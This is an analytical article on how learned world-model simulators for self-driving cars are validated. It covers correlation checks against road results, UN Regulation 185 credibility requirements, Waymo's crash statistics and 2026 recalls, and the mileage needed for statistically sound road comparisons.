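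The matching order is unlikely to be due to chance, since a random ranking of six versions has only a 1 in 720 chance of being exactly right. But successive versions of a product usually improve. If these six did, any measure that rises with general quality would have ranked them correctly, including measures that have little to do with safety. A company needs its simulator most when a new version is worse than the last one, so a convincing check would include several such versions to test whether the simulator can identify them before release.

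Correlation also does not measure whether the absolute rates match. A simulator that produced hazardous lane changes at ten times the real rate for every version would still correlate perfectly with the road. The researchers present the two behaviours as examples, so others may match less well, and neither behaviour is a collision.

Cao and colleagues found that scores from the second version of NAVSIM accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, a correlation of about 0.89. This is almost the same as Xiaomi's figure, but it is based on 83 planners, so the 95% interval is only 0.84 to 0.93. Their evidence is weaker in one respect, because they predicted results in another simulator, whereas Xiaomi used real cars.

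### Situations that the fleet has never recorded

In February, Waymo (2026) announced its own learned simulator, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data as well as camera images. In one example, Waymo's driving system evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. The simulation first follows a real event, then switches to generated sensor data.

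Waymo wants to do more than replay events with changes. A company spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the model can explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet", whereas ordinary simulation models depend on the road data a company has collected. This is plausible because a general-purpose model can learn from video unrelated to Waymo's cars.

These situations are also the hardest to validate. Xiaomi could compare simulated lane changes with real ones because its cars change lanes all the time, but there is no road result to compare for an event the fleet has never encountered. A model can also learn from video what a flooded street looks like without learning how far a car takes to stop there, which depends on the tyres and the depth of the water.

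Engineers can check such a simulator indirectly by keeping a set of recorded near misses out of its training data, simulating them with the policy that was driving at the time, and comparing the simulated outcomes with the recorded ones. If the simulator reproduces most of them, engineers have more reason to trust its predictions for similar events. They would still have less reason to trust its predictions for a tornado or a street full of loose animals.

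Waymo calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety. A realistic video of a car avoiding a crash shows what the simulator can produce, but not how often the real car would avoid that crash. Waymo's crash record on public roads is separate evidence.

### Changing a drive that really happened

Wayve's GAIA series has moved from generating plausible driving video towards testing. GAIA-1 (2023) had about 9 billion parameters and learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London. It generated video for one camera, guided by text and the car's actions. GAIA-2 (2025) generates up to five camera views and lets engineers set the weather, the time of day, the road layout and the positions of other road users. Wayve presented GAIA-3 in December 2025 as a tool for evaluating policies. It can regenerate a recorded drive with the car on a different path, without changing the rest of the scene.

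Keeping the rest of the scene fixed makes tests easier to compare, because any difference in the result comes from the car. But as with replayed traffic, the other drivers do not react when the car takes its new path.

The GAIA-2 report measures how realistic the generated video is and how closely the vehicles in it match their prescribed positions. A simulator needs realism and accurate positions, but these measurements don't show whether a policy that crashes in the generated scene would also crash on the road. Testing that requires a comparison like Xiaomi's.

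Tesla's simulator works on the same principle. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, described it as a network trained on the same recordings as the driving policy. The policy predicts the action from the images, and the simulator predicts the next images from the current ones and the action. Connecting the two in a loop lets the policy drive in simulation. Engineers can test a new policy in a past situation where an old one did badly, or add a hazard that was not in the recording.

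Training the policy and the simulator on the same data can leave both with the same gaps, even if the simulator's images improve. If the recordings contain hardly any overturned lorries, the policy may fail to recognise one, and the simulator may be unlikely to generate one. The policy would then pass its tests because they did not include that case. Adding hazards by hand helps only with those that engineers have thought of. Elluswamy illustrated the simulator with generated video, which, like Waymo's example, shows that the output looks realistic but not that the simulator's results match those on the road.

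### The argument against copying average drivers

Elluswamy also expects reinforcement learning in the simulator to take driving beyond human level. Tiancheng Lou, technology chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, argues that copying average human driving is not enough for a car with no driver to correct it. Pony.ai trains its policies in its own world model and competes with companies that rely more on imitation, so Lou has a commercial interest in this argument.

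The argument is partly right. If 10% of recorded drivers follow too closely, a perfectly cloned policy that samples from the recorded behaviour will do so 10% of the time. However, designers can have the policy choose the most common action, or train it only on careful drivers. A cloned policy also doesn't get tired or drunk. Cloning can therefore produce driving that is safer than the average of its recordings, as long as the policy handles unfamiliar situations well. It has much more trouble with manoeuvres that no recorded driver performed, such as a last-moment swerve that requires a very fast reaction.

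Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* supports Lou's conclusion, since adding reinforcement learning to imitation reduced failures in the hardest scenarios. But that experiment did not use a generated world, so it does not show whether such training needs a learned simulator.

### What a regulator asks of a simulator

A company can decide for itself how far to trust a simulator it uses only for development, but it must convince a regulator if it wants to use the results to win approval for a driverless car. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists as Regulation 185. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries with other approval systems, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News (2026) reports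 that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" under the new rules.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests. They do not set a required score. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Simulator results are part of that evidence, so assessors have to judge the simulator as well as the car.

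Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs on test coverage from Regulation 185, which takes effect in January 2027. Foretellix sells software that measures test coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these requirements. According to the quoted text, the manufacturer must explain how it chose its test scenarios and what measures and targets it used to decide that they cover the conditions the car is meant for. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures. Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety claims, so a large number of simulated kilometres is not sufficient by itself.

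The Global Technical Regulation is more specific about the simulator. A June 2026 amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also requires them to state the simulator's assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its error numerically, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no fixed level of realism, but the quality must be in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells conventional driving simulators.

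Authorities may require demonstrations, audits or more tests in addition to the manufacturer's documents, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft. They may also run some of their own checks virtually. Under a European Commission proposal of April 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, such tests should stay within what the toolchain can credibly simulate.

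A learned simulator makes it easier for engineers to meet the coverage requirement, but its error is harder to estimate. Suppose a car is meant to drive in 200 combinations of weather, light and road type, and road tests have covered 120 of them. A video generator can quickly produce the other 80, but the engineers can measure its error only on the 120 for which they have real results. They have to argue that the error is no worse on the rest. Engineers using a physics-based simulator have to make the same kind of argument, but they can point to the equations for light or tyre grip. A network with billions of parameters has no comparable part to inspect.

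Generated scenes also vary from run to run. If a policy fails in 10% of the versions of a scene that a model generates, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten independent runs will all miss it 35% of the time. Retraining the world model can change its errors, so developers have to repeat the comparison with real driving for each new version they use to produce safety evidence.

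Xiaomi's check of six policy versions would be a reasonable start for such a file, if its limits were stated. It supports using the simulator to compare versions of one policy on two behaviours. It would not support a numerical claim about collisions, because it did not compare simulated and real collision rates.

It is not yet clear how strictly assessors will apply these demands. The forum's working party was reviewing a guidance document for the new rules in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The rules do not automatically bind every country. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the global text into its own regulations, although the text may influence what American regulators consider credible.

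The UN has separate rules for driver assistance, which Regulation 185 does not cover. The version of those rules on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, includes an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. For driverless systems, according to Sidley, the draft also requires monitoring cars after release, reporting safety-relevant events and using them to revise the list of hazards. Those reports could also give simulator developers a record of rare events on real roads, which they lack before release and could use to check the simulator's predictions.

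## What the record on public roads can and cannot show

Fleets on public roads show how often cars actually crash, which simulators can only estimate. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Such a record could show which training method produces more reliable driving if two fleets differed in little besides their training, but the fleets of Waymo, Tesla and Wayve differ in almost every respect.

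### How the three companies train

Waymo combines imitation, reinforcement learning and learned simulation. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large network that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo calls it a world model, but the post does not specify whether the network predicts the result of each action the car might take. Waymo adapts the network into a driver, a simulator and a critic that grades driving. It then trains smaller networks to reproduce the large ones, and the small driver runs in the car.

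Waymo trains its driving policy by reinforcement learning in the simulator and on the fleet's mistakes. When the critic flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains the policy on it. This resembles DAgger, because the corrections apply to situations that the policy's own driving led to. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless miles now far exceed the miles in those recordings.

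The car carries lidar and radar as well as cameras, and uses detailed maps. A separate safety system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). This system is partly learned.

Tesla and Wayve use end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report, Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, while Wayve's software can work with many kinds of sensor. Wayve's system also maps the traffic as it develops and identifies safe paths through it.

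"End-to-end" describes what goes into a network and what comes out. An end-to-end policy can learn by copying drivers, by practising in a world model, or by both. Tesla and Wayve both have learned simulators, but neither the Reuters report nor Waymo's posts show how much of the driving on the road comes from imitation and how much from simulated practice.

### Waymo's crashes per mile

Waymo publishes the crash rates of its driverless cars alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. The human rates come from police reports and official mileage estimates, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The figures run to June 2026 and include crashes that other drivers caused.

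| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes in 8.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about two. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have none over that distance about 15% of the time.

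The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's total. This is possibly because a well-driven car can still be hit from behind, although the data do not show who was at fault.

About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo does not make a similar correction to the human rates of airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those rows.

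Newer cars explain little of the difference either. An insurance study over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Earlier crash comparisons using the same methods, including one over 56.7 million miles, passed peer review. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results of the 56.7-million-mile comparison as 85% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

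This is strong evidence that Waymo's service as a whole crashes less than the average driver on the same city streets. But it covers many software versions and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

### Tesla's investigations and Wayve's first months

Tesla faces several US investigations. *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a Tesla using an automated driving feature crashed into a Texas house in June and killed a woman inside. *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in October regulators were examining whether the company's driverless taxis speed near schools.

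A third investigation concerns the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or brake pedal. The regulator is reviewing how Tesla certified the vehicle (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*), so the investigation is not evidence about how well the policy drives. Tesla had put only a few Cybercabs into service in Austin, and The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* describes a launch restricted to employees and fans.

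None of these investigations provides a crash rate, which requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. Tesla's supervised miles also need to be counted separately from its driverless ones, because a supervising driver can prevent a crash that the policy would have caused by taking over in time. A supervised crash rate therefore measures the person and the software together.

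Wayve launched its London taxi service with Uber in September 2026 and has agreed to supply Uber's network with robotaxis built by Stellantis. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in a van in Japan by March 2028, but Nissan's technology chief told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into" the software "and see how it makes decisions."

The London service is too new for a useful comparison with Waymo. Suppose it had 100 cars that each drove 100 miles a day for 90 days, or 900,000 miles. At Waymo's rate, they would average 0.6 injury crashes over that distance. Even if they had none, that could not show that Wayve's cars were as safe as Waymo's, even on the assumption that London's streets were no harder to drive on than those of San Francisco or Phoenix.

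### How many miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to test for them. Suppose human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−r × m)

To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is no higher than the human one, this chance has to be 5% or less when r is the human rate. The fleet then needs

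m = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it is about 578 million. Showing that the fleet has at most half the human rate would take 550 million miles without a death.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to the first figure, but Waymo considers them too few to test deaths separately and counts deaths together with serious injuries. The national average is also the wrong benchmark for a fleet that mostly drives in cities, because it includes freeways and country roads.

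### A flooded road

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but Waymo's 2026 recalls give good reason to doubt this. In May, the company recalled 3,791 vehicles after a single event. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

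The car had detected the danger, so the fault lay in how it responded. Nothing in the filing links this response to a particular training method. The policy could have learned to slow down and continue by copying drivers who had encountered only shallow water, which would be another case of survivorship bias. It could also have been trained in a simulator where deep water did no harm, or the car could have been following a badly chosen rule written by an engineer.

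Waymo first responded by changing its cars' maps and adding weather restrictions to keep them off such roads when flooding was likely. This can prevent accidents immediately, but it does not make the driving policy better at judging water.

### Closed lanes, before and after the fix

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in April, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

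The filing gives two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the construction zones, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that the first is a fault in perception and the second a fault in planning, though the results are similar. The commentary also rejects the idea that the recall simply exposes a flaw in world models. The filing supports that caution, since it does not mention how Waymo trained or simulated the cars' behaviour.

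Waymo's fix addressed both possibilities. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

The problem came back between 1 October and 9 November, when Waymo's cars had 11 more incidents involving closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in late November.

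Waymo's published procedure is to test such improvements in its simulator and have the critic check them before release. If the company followed it here, the June software passed those tests and still failed on the road. That would suggest that the simulated construction zones left out something important, or that the critic's standards were too low. But without the number of freeway miles driven before and after the update, nobody outside the company can tell whether the incidents became rarer.

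In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus, then passed it while its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo finished updating its software that November. A year later NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

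These events hardly affect Waymo's crash statistics. The company reported no collisions in the autumn freeway incidents or in the school-bus incidents behind its recall, and the published comparison excludes freeways. A fleet can therefore have a very low crash rate and still repeatedly mishandle a situation that could kill a road worker or a child.

### When thousands of cars share one policy

If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will usually read it correctly. But Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a layout, others are likely to misread it too, as the seven incidents on 18 May suggest.

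A record without deaths is weaker evidence of safety when the cars in a fleet share the same errors. Suppose a fleet meets a situation, on average once every 500 million miles, that causes seven fatal crashes with one death each. Its average rate is then 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, higher than the human rate of 1.09, but it has a 58% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without a death. If the deaths were independent, that chance would be only 2% at the same average rate.

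A simulator should be especially useful for finding errors of this kind, because one scene can expose a fault in every car, provided the simulator generates that scene.

### What else affects the crash rate

Even a precise crash rate would describe the whole service, and the trained policy is only one part of it. The most obvious complication is the separate safety check, which stops some of the dangerous paths the policy proposes. If policy A proposes 100 dangerous paths per million miles and its check stops 99% of them, A's cars carry out one. If policy B proposes 50 over the same distance and its check stops 95%, B's cars carry out 2.5. A's fleet would then have the better record even though its policy is worse.

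Sensors and maps can have a similar effect. Radar can detect a vehicle through fog that hides it from a camera, and a map can show a stop sign hidden by a branch. Crash rates also vary by operating area. In Waymo's comparisons, human drivers had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, a larger difference than many improvements to a driving policy would make. Waymo's flood restrictions and extra remote assistance can also reduce accidents without changing the policy.

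The companies draw opposite conclusions from their own experience. Waymo's head of onboard software warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Wayve's engineers argue that hand-written safety rules fail in unusual situations nobody planned for. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

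### A fair test on the road

A fair road test would compare two policies with the same network design, recordings and training budget, but only one would use a world model in training. The other should learn from examples of recovery as well as ordinary driving. Engineers would train each version several times, since two runs of the same method can differ noticeably.

They would then install the policies in identical cars and randomly choose which one drives each day. Maps, safety checks, weather limits and remote staff would be the same for both, and neither the staff nor the people classifying crashes would know which policy was driving. The software could not change until the test ended.

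The test would also need a great many miles. If the policies have true event rates of a and b, each has to drive about

m = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies this to Waymo's current crash rates and to a hypothetical safety check that rejects one planned path every 1,000 miles.

| Event counted | Miles per policy to detect a 20% reduction | Miles per policy to detect a 50% reduction |
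|---|---|---|
| Crash with serious injury or death | 32 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Crash with any injury | 530 million | 70 million |
| Path rejected by the safety check | 350,000 | 47,000 |

A fleet driving five million miles a week would need about four years to detect a 20% difference in injury crashes, and the policies would be obsolete by then. The same fleet could detect a halving in about seven months, so a road test is practical if the world model makes a large difference.

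Engineers can compare policies within days by counting rejected paths, but the count covers only dangers that the check can detect. If neither the policy nor the check detects a construction zone, the car enters it without a rejection. Before relying on this comparison, engineers would have to show that policies with fewer rejected paths also have fewer crashes.

The test would also expose the public to a weaker policy. A safety driver reduces the risk but also prevents many of the crashes that the test is supposed to count. Engineers could avoid the risk by running the second policy in the background and recording what it would have done, but this would only be an open-loop test, the kind that ranked comma.ai's worst policy first.
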